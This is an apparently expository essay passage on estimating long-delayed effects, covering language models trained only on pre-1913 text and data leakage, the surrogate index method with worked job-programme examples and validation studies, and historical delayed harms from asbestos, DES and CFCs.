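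In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built such a model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters. Its training text dates from 1700 to 1913 and comes almost entirely from books in Harvard's library. They tested it on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated between 1700 and 2025. One test measured how improbable a short description of each event was under the model. This improbability began to rise for events around 1913 and was higher for later events, while under a current model it stayed flat.

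High surprise, meaning that a model assigns low probability to a text, is weak evidence that the model knows nothing of the period the text covers, because surprise can also be high when the training data contains only a little about that period. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off in 1840, tested on chronicles that scholars compiled later. Surprise rose for the later years, but it also rose in other models of older text, including one whose training collection contained a chronicle used in the test.

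Luo and colleagues therefore also asked their model direct questions. Under strict marking, the best version correctly answered questions on 6.2% of the events before its cut-off and 0.1% of those after it. The 0.1% is only weak evidence that later text was kept out of the training data, because the model recalls very little even of what it was supposed to learn. If it recalled later events in its training text at the same 6.2% rate, then between 1% and 2% of later events would have slipped in. This is a very rough estimate, because 0.1% is a single event. Talkie-1930, a larger model with a cut-off in 1930, recalled 34.5% of earlier events and no later ones under the same marking, yet Luo and colleagues report that it can name the American president in 1936.

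Models meant to learn only from old text can still pick up later knowledge in several ways. Libraries often date a journal by the year it began, so a volume printed decades later can pass a filter for old text. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to this cause, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Scanned books also carry modern stamps and editors' notes. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on examples that a current model helped write, which can introduce modern ideas. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues wrote each example answer using only words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

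Even a small leak of later information into the training data could spoil a test about slow harms, because people write much more about materials that turned out to be deadly than about ones that turned out to be safe. Suppose a test asks about 50 harmful and 50 harmless materials, and the model has no foresight. It has learned from misdated journals that 10 of the materials are harmful, and it calls the other 90 safe. It gets 60 of the 100 right and every warning it gives is correct, so to the tester it would look like a cautious forecaster with real insight.

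The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Nobody would ask a model trained on records up to 1913 about one particular dust unless that dust had later proved harmful, so the tester would have to include many dusts that never harmed anyone.

None of these tests measures whether a model can predict events after its cut-off. They show that the model has no information about those events, which is only a precondition for testing prediction. Luo and colleagues mention such retrospective forecasting as a possible future use.

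### Predicting the results of trials

Trials with unpublished results avoid much of this problem, because their outcomes can't have been in the model's training data. Researchers have begun to use language models to predict what will happen to individual participants in randomised trials. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports that these predictions are typically biased and that their accuracy can vary a lot between kinds of people, but it proposes a way to use them without biasing the trial's results.

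A simplified version shows why biased predictions can be harmless in a trial. In the earlier example of a coin-toss trial, 30 of the 100 treated patients and 40 of the 100 untreated patients died. Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk of death for every patient. The treated group did better than predicted by 20 percentage points and the untreated group by 10, so the drug still appears to lower the death rate by 10 points. The model's bias cancels out because the coin toss makes the two groups alike on average. Predictions that distinguish sicker patients from healthier ones remove some of the random variation between the groups, so the same trial gives a more precise answer.

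Leakage here unexpectedly hides the drug's effect. If the model has memorised who died, its predictions match the outcomes in both groups exactly, so the drug appears to make no difference.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) checks for this problem in three trials. The data from one were private, so the model, a version of GPT-4o mini, is unlikely to have been trained on them. In another, the predictions didn't improve precision, which suggests that the model wasn't drawing on the results. The third, which involved articles from five journals, was more worrying. For that trial, the researchers compared the model's answers to a direct question about citations with its ratings of qualities such as how well an article was written. The ratings were more useful for all five journals, whereas a model that had memorised the citation counts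 might be expected to do best on the direct question. The researchers describe this as a small exploratory check and say they don't know what is in the model's training data. They are particularly concerned about well-publicised datasets.

This method still needs the real outcomes, because the predictions only make the comparison between the two groups more precise. For the insulating board, somebody would have to wait 30 years before the predictions were of any use.

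None of these studies was designed to test whether a model can predict an effect that takes years or decades to appear. Published long trials would be the obvious place to start, but the older a trial is, the more likely it is that the model's training data includes its results, because people have had more time to write about them. A model trained only on text from before the results came out would avoid this problem, but existing models with early cut-offs retain information about only a modest share of the events of their own time.

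## Estimating a delayed effect from old records and a short trial

A city can estimate a thirty-year effect in a few months if it runs a short trial and uses old records to work out what the early results usually lead to. Medical researchers have long done something similar with surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for a much later outcome. In a cancer trial, for example, they may measure tumours because they can't wait to see how long every patient lives. Of all statistical methods, combining a short trial with old records comes closest to putting into practice the idea that records can supply what an agent's own feedback leaves out. The agent sees the early effects of its action and uses the records of people who lived earlier to estimate the later effects.

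*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that many technology companies now use. It needs two datasets. The first comes from the short trial and records whether each person got the treatment, some early measurements s, and some background facts x, such as age, that the treatment can't have changed. The second contains long-term records of other people, which include s, x and the late outcome y. These records don't have to mention the treatment, which may be newer than they are, so neither dataset has to contain both the treatment and the late outcome.

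From the records, the analyst learns the surrogate index:

h(s, x) = average of y among people in the records with early measurements s and background x

She then calculates h for everyone in the trial, which gives each of them a predicted late outcome, and compares the two groups:

estimated late effect = average h among the treated − average h among the untreated

The early measurements can be of quite different kinds. If a school tries smaller classes, s might include scores in mathematics and reading, and the records determine how much each score counts in predicting who will finish school. Without an index, analysts often weigh such results by judgement.

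### A job programme

Suppose a programme helps unemployed people find work, and a city wants to know how much it adds to their earnings over nine years. At the end of a six-month trial, 50% of the people in the programme have a job, compared with 40% of those outside it. The city's old records show that people who had a job after six months went on to earn an average of $70,000 over nine years, while those without one earned an average of $50,000.

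The average h is 0.5 × $70,000 + 0.5 × $50,000 = $60,000 in the programme and 0.4 × $70,000 + 0.6 × $50,000 = $58,000 outside it, so the estimated effect is $2,000 per person. Multiplying the rise in early employment, 0.10, by the $20,000 associated with an early job in the records gives the same answer.

This answer is right under three conditions. The first is that people were assigned to the programme at random, or at least at random among those with the same background. A trial can guarantee this.

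The second condition is surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice formulated in 1989:

P(y | s, x, treated) = P(y | s, x, untreated)

The assumption is that once we know a person's early measurements and background, knowing whether they got the treatment doesn't help predict the late outcome. This fails if the programme also affects later earnings in ways other than through early employment. For example, it might teach people to negotiate their pay, which would add $500 to everyone's earnings whether or not they have a job after six months. The true effect would then be $2,500.

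Surrogacy can also fail when every effect of the programme passes through early employment, because of confounding between s and y. Suppose determined people are more likely to find a job quickly and also earn more later. Part of the $20,000 then reflects their determination. If the job itself is worth only $12,000, the true effect is $1,200. Surrogacy fails because people who found a job without the programme are more determined, on average, than people who needed its help. Among those with a job after six months, being in the programme therefore helps to predict later earnings.

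The third condition is comparability, which requires the relation between s and y to be the same in the records as in the trial. Athey and colleagues write that earlier work on surrogates relied on this condition without stating it formally. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the example of a job-training trial in Guatemala whose analysts take the link between early and late employment from Mexican social security data. Comparability would fail if a job after six months led to a career in one country and to three months of casual work in the other.

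| What is true of the programme | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| It adds $500 that bypasses early employment | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| An early job is worth only $12,000 | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Both of these problems occur | $2,000 | $1,700 |

The estimate is the same in every row because the two datasets are the same. The errors can also cancel. If an early job is worth $12,000 and another $800 of the effect bypasses the job, the true effect is exactly $2,000, even though surrogacy fails in two ways.

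Using several early measurements makes a bypass less likely. Athey and colleagues describe a company that judges advertisements by clicks, because people who clicked on its earlier, informative advertisements often bought something. A clickbait advertisement would get many clicks but sell nothing. If the company also measured how long people stayed on its website, it would probably notice that these visitors weren't interested in the product.

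### If nothing shows in the first month

This method would miss the lung disease caused by the cheap insulating board. The building agent's early measurements are invoices and complaints, which are the same with or without the board. The average h is therefore the same in both groups, and the estimated effect on lung disease is zero, however good the old records are and however many people the fibre will kill. Assuming surrogacy for these measurements rules out any harm that doesn't show up in them.

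The method becomes useful if the trial measures something closer to the hidden state. Suppose a scan can detect fibres in a lung, and old hospital records show that 1 in 200 people with fibres in their lungs later developed the disease, compared with 1 in 1,000 people without. The city runs a trial, scans the residents after 30 days, and finds fibres in 60% of those who live with the board and 10% of those who don't. Multiplying the difference in fibre rates by the difference in disease rates gives 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002, or two more cases for every 1,000 residents who live with the board. The city has this estimate 30 years before the disease would appear.

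The estimate still depends on the new fibre behaving like the old ones. A fibre that dissolves after two years could produce the same scans on day 30 but cause much less disease. Another might also give off a vapour that harms the kidneys, which a lung scan would not show.

### Tests against outcomes that people waited for

Researchers can check the method by applying it to trials that have already run for years. They hide the late outcomes, estimate the long-term effect from the early data, and compare the estimate with the effect the trial actually found.

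Athey and colleagues did this with a job programme for welfare recipients that California introduced in the 1980s. In a trial in Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. Over that time, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late outcomes and learned the index from 13,725 people in three other parts of California, without using data on which of them had been in the programme.

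| Early data used | Estimate from the surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. An estimate that assumed the early effect would last would have been almost twice as large as that result. For earnings, the index estimated an effect of $239 a quarter, compared with $249 in the full trial.

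This result has two limitations. First, the nine-year average includes the first 18 months, which contributed about 30% of the total effect, so the index had to predict only the rest. It still predicted that part well. The figures imply a predicted effect of 5.0 points over the remaining 30 quarters and an actual effect of 5.3. Second, we know that six quarters are enough only because we have the nine-year results. An analyst who stopped after one quarter would have reported a sixth of the true effect, with a small standard error.

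Athey and colleagues had the complete data, so they could also test the conditions. With six quarters of early data, knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction of later employment, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because the employment rate over the nine years was about 1 percentage point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records, a small but statistically clear difference.

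Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of possible effects when each assumption is dropped in turn. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without comparability, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, dropping either assumption leaves every effect possible.

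The method did worse in a broader test. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine randomised trials in poorer countries, with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The treatments included cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy. In their main analysis, they learned the index from each trial's own control group, so differences between places could not cause the errors. The index underestimated effects by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, about half the average true effect of 0.105. The shortfall hardly changed across five ways of building the index.

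Bernard and colleagues think that the early surveys missed some of the routes by which the treatments worked. For example, deworming might raise a child's income partly through social skills that nobody measured. They also suggest that the prediction models pulled forecasts too far towards the average. But even an ideal forecast stays near the average when the early measurements are weak predictors of a person's outcome, and this doesn't distort the estimate if those measurements capture the entire effect of the treatment. The missing routes are therefore the more convincing explanation.

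They found no sign that better predictions of the late outcome led to better estimates of the treatment's effect. In the simulated companies, too, a model could forecast cash and customers well but get the effect of the managers' decisions wrong. A parent's wealth may predict a child's later income very well, but it can't show a deworming pill's effect on that income, because the pill doesn't change the parent's wealth.

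Adding background facts to the index usually made the estimates worse, even though it should reduce confounding. Bernard and colleagues suggest that leaving out something like wealth inflates the link between early and late outcomes, and that this partly cancels the error from the missing routes, as in the job-programme example. They advise against relying on this cancellation.

They propose treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. For a programme that helps people, a low estimate is cautious. For the insulating board, it would be incautious, because a method that finds only half of a benefit may also find only half of a harm. The trials don't show how much larger the bias would be after 30 years. It seemed to grow with the time between the early data and the outcome, but the increase was not statistically significant. Bernard and colleagues add that researchers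 mostly pay for long follow-ups when they expect an effect to last, so these trials may be unusually easy to predict.

### Company experiments

Technology companies can test the method far more often, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix with 1,098 versions of its recommendation system. It used the first 14 days of a measurement to predict its average over 63 days. Statistical conclusions based on the index matched those based on the full data about 95% of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% also merited launch on the 63-day results, and these made up 65% of all the versions that merited launch. None of the versions chosen using the index was significantly harmful on the 63-day results.

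The 95% agreement should be compared with the 79% that a rule could reach by always answering "no clear effect", since about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant. (The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, so the two sets of conclusions could agree at most 92.5% of the time, not 95%.) The 65% matters more to the company, which would have to run about 53% more experiments to find as many good versions as before. That is easy if each one takes two weeks instead of two months.

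Netflix can accept a method that is right on average over many small decisions, since the most a mistake can do is make a list of films slightly worse. If tests on boards miss a lung disease, testing more boards can't make up for it.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that the index worked over a longer period in another company's data. After the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. The researchers also used the index to decide which customers should get which treatment. When they instead based that decision directly on one to six months of revenue, they couldn't detect any improvement on what the company was already doing.

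*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects industry lessons from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft, for instance, had reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

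However, the participants said reversals are more common in some cases, including changes to content quality, changes to prices, and aggressive ways of making money from games. Facebook once removed some of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

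These reversals happened where a company offered people something immediately attractive that gradually wore out their patience. A cheap building material that slowly poisons people resembles these cases more than it resembles an ordinary change to a website. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' belief that reversals are rare rests on limited evidence, because few companies run long experiments or publish them. Companies also tend to stop an experiment early if it is obviously going badly, so they know more about the later effects of good changes than of bad ones.

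The participants expected an index learned from ordinary records to be biased on their platforms. Someone with a lot of free time uses a service heavily this week and also in six months, which makes this week's use seem to affect later use more than it does. Two organisations had still found that such an index led to much the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome.

An index also tends to produce narrow margins of error because it removes the random variation in people's later lives. In the nine trials that Bernard and colleagues studied, its standard errors were about half as large as those from the actual outcomes. But the margins cover only chance variation. If half the effect comes through a route the index doesn't measure, a larger sample only makes the estimate of the other half more precise.

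All these tests involve much less extrapolation than the city needs. The California study predicted an outcome over a period 6 times as long as its early data, and the Netflix study 4.5 times. Sigerson and colleagues' standard problem is to predict activity at 6 months from 7 days of data, a factor of about 26. The city has to extrapolate from 30 days to 30 years, a factor of 365.

### Repairs for confounded surrogates

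Statisticians have proposed fixes for each way the conditions fail. Confounding between s and y gets the most attention because it can reverse the answer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to a service might increase use in the short term but drive people away in the long term, even though short-term use and loyalty go together in the records. This is called the surrogate paradox.

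One repair is to learn the link between s and y from earlier randomised experiments. Suppose one old job programme raised early employment by 0.05 and nine-year earnings by $600, and another raised them by 0.15 and $1,800. Both results imply that an early job is worth $12,000 in nine-year earnings. Differences in people's determination can't explain this, because a coin toss decided who joined. Statisticians call a coin toss used this way an instrument. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) applies the idea to large collections of experiments that each have a small effect.

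When effects are small, chance differences between groups can also mislead an analyst. One experiment may happen to put slightly more determined people in its programme than in its control group, which raises both early employment and later earnings. If an analyst plots the late effects of many such experiments against their early effects, these chance differences reproduce the inflated $20,000. Sigerson and colleagues note that the pattern appears even in fake experiments, where the analyst shuffles the labels so that no treatment has any effect. A simple remedy is to split each experiment's participants at random into two halves and take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. The chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer produce a false link.

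Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, drop the individual records altogether. They used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, where they saw evidence that both surrogacy and comparability fail. They predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days by finding the past experiments whose effects followed the most similar course and learning from how those effects continued. Each experiment counts as a single observation, so the method needs at least as many finished experiments as early measurements, and usually far more.

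Both repairs require many past experiments that ran long enough to measure the delayed outcome. A company can accumulate these in a few years if the outcome takes 55 days to appear, but no city has 196 randomised trials of building materials with 30 years of follow-up.

Other repairs use ordinary records. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that use measured stand-ins for a hidden common cause. For example, a city can't observe people's determination, but it might know how many applications they sent and how often they missed appointments, which both reveal something about it. These methods need suitable stand-ins and further assumptions about how the stand-ins relate to the hidden cause.

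If the records also show who got the treatment, an analyst can measure the confounding in the early outcome and assume that it is just as large in the late one. *Nonparametric Heterogeneous Long-term Causal Effect Estimation via Data Combination* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption. Suppose that, in the records, participants in a job programme earned $1,500 less than other people in the first year and $1,000 less in the ninth, because the programme took people with poor prospects. A trial finds that the programme actually raises first-year earnings by $500. The records therefore understate the first-year effect by $2,000. If they understate the ninth-year effect by the same amount, the programme raises ninth-year earnings by $1,000.

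This might be reasonable for earnings, which depend on much the same things in the first year as in the ninth. It would not work for the insulating board, because income and smoking confound its effect on lung disease much more over 30 years than over 30 days.

### Later treatments, and treatments that continue

Old records also include the effects of what people did after the action being studied. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) considers a firm that invests in its customers through measures such as training or discounts. Say that investing $1 brings in $1 of revenue this month and 50 cents next month, so its true effect is $1.50. But the firm also tends to invest more in customers that are growing. For every extra dollar of revenue this month, it invests another 40 cents next month, which brings in 40 cents more. In the records,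 each extra dollar of early revenue therefore goes with $1.90 of total revenue, and the index attributes all of it to the first investment.

To correct this, the analyst estimates what the later investment contributed and subtracts it from the outcome before learning the index. In the example, she subtracts the 40 cents and recovers $1.50. Over a longer period, she removes the effect of the last investment first, then the one before it, and so on.

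For buildings, the error could go in the opposite direction. If landlords had removed any board that made their tenants cough, the records would show very little lung disease after early coughing. An index learned from those records would give coughing little weight, and the city might leave the board in place. The correction would help only if the records included the removals.

Battocchi and colleagues prove their result under what they call a Markovian assumption. They assume that, in each period, past investments affect the future only through what the firm has measured about the customer, and that nothing unmeasured influences both the next investment and the revenue.

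A treatment that continues after the trial violates the surrogacy assumption. Suppose two people have identical scans on day 30, but only one lives with the insulating board. That person will keep breathing the dust for decades, so who has the board still matters for their later health, even though their scans match. Most changes to an online service also continue after the trial, because a company that adopts a new design keeps it.

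*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles this with a chain of predictions. The analyst divides the future into intervals, learns from the experiment how the measurements in one interval lead to those in the next under the treatment, and uses a surrogate index only for the last interval. Hartog and colleagues describe a related method, published by Tran and co-authors in 2024, that extends the results of a single experiment into the future. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and that the rules for how the state changes stay the same over time.

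A month-long trial of the board could supply the first link of such a chain. If scans could detect each of the ten stages of lung damage, the city would see about 1 lung in 36 complete the first stage. It would not see any lung leave the eighth stage, so it would have to take the later rates from old hospital records or assume they all equal the first. The month's scans would be the same whether the rates are equal and the disease takes 30 years on average, or damage usually stops at the fourth stage and hardly anybody falls ill.

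### Twenty decisions and a million logs

An agent that can't run even a short trial may still have logs of other people's decisions. Suppose a city wants to evaluate a 20-year plan for maintaining the insulating board. The plan specifies whether an inspector should seal the surface or leave it alone each year. In the old logs, inspectors made this choice as if by tossing a coin, so there is no confounding.

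The most direct approach is to find buildings where the inspectors happened to follow the plan exactly and see what happened to the residents. The chance that 20 coin tosses all match the plan is 1 in 1,048,576 (2^20). A city with logs of 10,000 buildings has about a 1% chance of finding even one match. To find 2,000, it would need logs of about two billion buildings. Each year added to the plan doubles the number of buildings needed.

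If what happens next year depends only on the board's condition now and on what the inspector does, the city can estimate the plan's effect even though no building followed the entire plan. In any given year, about 5,000 of its 10,000 buildings will match the plan, and the city can use them to estimate how often a sound board starts to crumble, or a crumbling one gets worse, under that year's choice. It then chains the 20 yearly estimates together, and almost every building's log contributes to at least one of them.

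One intermediate assumption is that only the last five years of decisions matter. A building then has to match the plan only over those five years, and 1 in 32 does, which leaves about 312 buildings for each step. The city can learn more from the logs when the relevant past is shorter.

But the logs leave out the hidden state. If a board crumbled for ten years before anyone sealed it, the residents have fibres in their lungs, yet the logs list the building in the same condition as one whose board was always sound, so the chain predicts the same amount of disease for both. The city could correct this by adding years of past exposure to each building's description, but only if it already knew that past exposure matters and the old inspectors had recorded it.

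### An assumption that the two datasets can't test

Surrogacy, the Markovian repair and the chain over 20 years all assume that the past affects the future only through what is recorded about the present. This assumption is stronger than the present-state claim, which is about a complete description of the world, because no record is complete. The methods need a few recorded measurements to be enough, so they depend on a form of the window claim, with s as the window.

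The index h(s, x) doesn't depend on the claim that effects fade, and it can predict an effect that stays the same for decades or grows. The scan on day 30 led to an estimate of two more cases of lung disease per 1,000 residents after 30 years, which contradicts the idea that the board's effects end within the month. Such an estimate can therefore count against one version of a short-range prior, but only for someone who accepts another version for the measurements in question.

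The agent can't tell from the short trial and the long records whether that acceptance is justified. Athey and colleagues prove that, when neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome, the three conditions together have no testable implications. Any such data could come from a world where the conditions hold and the index is right, or from one where an effect bypasses s and the index is wrong. The likelihood ratio between those worlds is 1, as it was for the building agent after its month of invoices. The agent's estimate of the delayed effect therefore depends on an untestable assumption about s.

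Testing surrogacy means following the same people from the treatment through the early measurements to the late outcome, as the researchers in California did for nine years. Sigerson and colleagues also conclude that validating an index requires at least some long experiments. The city could run a partial check sooner by using its day-30 scans to predict the year-5 scans, then comparing the prediction with the actual results. A large error would show that the index was missing something, but a small one would still leave the next 25 years untested, including any harm that starts in year 20.

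Other people's completed follow-ups can help estimate the delayed effect of a new treatment if it resembles the treatments already studied. Athey and colleagues propose a public library that lists, for each kind of programme, the smallest set of early measurements that has matched the long-run results. If the day-30 scan had correctly predicted the disease for five earlier fibrous boards, the city would have some reason to trust it for a sixth.

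Participants in the industry workshop generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind as those used to build it, and that it can go out of date. One participant described how the prediction can fail when people target the early measurement. If activity on day 7 has always predicted activity on day 60, a team can send every user a notification on day 7, which raises the prediction without making anyone more loyal. A manufacturer who knew that the city approved boards by their day-30 scans could similarly make the fibre too thin for the scanner to detect.

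## How long effects last in the records we have

For decades, British builders installed a real version of the insulating board, which contained brown asbestos, to protect buildings against fire. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), the board's extensive use appears to be a key reason former building workers have such a high risk of mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lung. It is almost always fatal, often within a year of the first symptoms.

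Asbestos is one of several cases in which people kept records long enough to test a short-range prior. The fading claim is the easiest version to test, because one well-established late effect of an action refutes it for that action. The window claim fails if two cases with the same recent observations tend to turn out differently because of something earlier. The present-state claim is much harder to refute, because its defenders can always suggest that some unrecorded feature of the present carried the effect.

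### Asbestos and mesothelioma

Mesothelioma killed about 2,500 people a year in Great Britain in the 2010s, around ten times as many as in the early 1970s. In 2024 it killed 2,146. The disease typically appears at least 30 years after someone first inhales asbestos fibres, so most people now dying of it were exposed during the heavy industrial use of asbestos from 1950 to 1980. Men born in 1935–39, who were young when that use peaked, have among the highest death rates at any given age, and men born earlier or later have lower rates. If better diagnosis alone explained the increase in deaths, rates at a given age should have kept rising in later generations.

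Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes how doctors traced mesothelioma, a very rare cancer, to asbestos. It is a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies of hazards. In 1955 a South African doctor named Sleggs noticed several cases in the middle of the asbestos mining areas and sent some to a pathologist, Wagner. The two toured the area and asked the families and colleagues of the dead about the patients' past contact with asbestos. They found contact in 45 of 47 cases, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. The cancer appeared an average of about 40 years after exposure.

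This record had no comparison group, and many healthy people in a mining district have also been near asbestos. But even if 80% of the local population had been, the probability of finding at least 45 exposed people among 47 patients by coincidence would be only about 1 in 450. A more serious worry is that families who knew what the doctors suspected may have tried harder to remember contact with asbestos.

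Other records lacked that weakness. In London, Newhouse used a hospital's pathology records from 1917 to 1964. Of 76 people with mesothelioma, over half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. In the United States, a company refused to let Selikoff see its files, so he used trade union records. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

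According to *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas*, the risk of mesothelioma is almost zero in the first 10 years after asbestos exposure, then grows roughly with the square of the time beyond those 10 years. The yearly risk after 40 years is therefore about nine times the risk after 20, because 30² is nine times 10². If the city kept the building agent's files open for 10 years instead of 30 days, the agent would still see almost none of these cancers.

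A short exposure to asbestos can be enough to cause fatal cancer. In *Cancer mortality in a cohort of asbestos textile workers*, 6 of the 23 people who died of pleural cancer had worked at the company for less than a year, and the death rate showed no significant trend with length of employment.

The delay looked shorter when the record covered fewer years. *Epidemiology and Clinical Aspects of Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma* reports that in a Western Australian register, the average delay between first exposure to asbestos and diagnosis was 26 years for people diagnosed in 1960–79 and 52 years for those diagnosed in 2010–19. The average rose because people with longer delays entered the register later, not because the disease had slowed down. Someone first exposed in 1950 who fell ill by 1970, for example, had a delay of at most 20 years. *First and subsequent asbestos exposures in relation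 to mesothelioma and lung cancer* describes a factory where 37 workers had died of mesothelioma by 1996, and eight more years of follow-up added another 31 deaths.

Gee and Greenberg call a related problem the "latency lacuna". Factories keep improving their dust control, so at any time few people have worked under the current conditions long enough to fall ill. A study of a regulated British factory, presented in 1964, suggested that the hazard might have been eliminated, but the workers in the newer conditions had not had time to develop the cancers.

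The delay in recognising the danger came partly from biology and partly from a failure to check early evidence. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw an asbestos worker who told him that the other nine people in his workroom had all died, at around the age of thirty. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906, and nobody checked it. Early lung scarring from asbestos could have prompted controls decades before anyone knew about mesothelioma.

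Asbestos is a counterexample to the fading claim on any timescale shorter than a working life. It is also a counterexample to the window claim for the observations people ordinarily make, since a former carpenter and a former clerk can have the same medical files for 30 years and still face very different risks. It is consistent with the present-state claim, because the fibres are still in the carpenter's lungs.

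### The daughters of women who took DES

From 1938, doctors prescribed the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriages. It harmed people who had not been born when their mothers took it. In the 1960s, doctors found a cluster of young women aged 15 to 22 with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* explains that this was unusual because vaginal cancer is rare, is commonly of a different type, and mostly affects women over 50.

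Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston compared eight patients with 32 young women of similar age without the cancer. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 women's mothers had. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of all seven exposed women being among the eight patients would be less than one in two million. Herbst published the finding in 1971, and DES stopped being sold in the United States for use in pregnancy that year.

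A study of eight patients and 32 controls was enough to link DES to the disease because almost no one that age developed it without exposure. About 1 in 750 exposed daughters did. If DES had instead caused one extra case of a common illness in every 750 women, a study that small would not have detected it.

The mothers' health, rather than DES, could explain the cancers, since doctors gave DES to women with difficult pregnancies. Herbst's group found that the patients' mothers differed from the other mothers in other ways too, including having had more previous miscarriages. But difficult pregnancies were common long before DES, and they had not produced this cancer in teenagers. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) links the cancer to exposure in the first 16 weeks of pregnancy, which fits damage to developing tissue.

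The effects on the daughters later in life are less certain. One early comparison of 3,650 daughters with 1,202 unexposed women found no increase in breast cancer, but *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* notes that their average age was only 38. Large cohort studies have since found an association.

*Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compares women born in 1947–71, when doctors prescribed DES most often, with women born earlier. It uses cancer registries covering about 91% of the American population.

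| Age at diagnosis | Cases observed | Cases expected | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 135 | 39 | 3.4 (0.9 to 28.5) |
| 45–49 | 186 | 58 | 3.2 (1.1 to 15.8) |
| 50–54 | 217 | 112 | 1.9 (1.0 to 4.5) |
| 55–59 | 154 | 161 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.6) |
| 60–64 | 112 | 62 | 1.8 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| 65–69 | 64 | 45 | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.2) |

These registries don't record whose mother took the drug, so White and colleagues had to treat every woman born in those years as possibly exposed. If 3% of them were exposed, those women would need about 80 times the normal rate to produce the ratio of 3.4 in the first row. That seems high, given that a cohort with documented exposure had about 27 times the normal rate (4 cases where 0.15 were expected), and those 4 cases were in younger women. Chance may explain some of the difference. White and colleagues also acknowledge that the generations may differ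 in other risk factors.

So a delay of 15 to 20 years is well established, and a delay of over 40 years is plausible. The case bears on the fading claim in the same way as asbestos, except that the drug did not have to stay in the body, because the change in the tissue persisted after the drug had gone. Ninety per cent of the vaginal lesions occur alongside adenosis, which is glandular tissue in a place where it doesn't normally grow.

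### CFCs, where a prediction came first

People learned about the harms of asbestos and DES from the victims, but chemists warned them about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Industry had used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans since the 1930s, partly because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made them dangerous. The gases would drift up intact until ultraviolet light broke them apart, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from that light. Each chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

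Scientists predicted ozone loss without any record of past loss to learn from. They worked out a process that takes decades by combining laboratory measurements that take minutes. They were correct about the cause, but nobody expected the most dramatic effect, the severe thinning of ozone over Antarctica.

In 1985, British scientists at the Halley research station reported that ozone overhead was falling sharply each spring. They had been measuring it for decades and had not set out to test the prediction about CFCs. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), satellites then showed the thinning covered an area the size of a continent. The lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead) in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. Before 1979, nobody had observed a value below 220.

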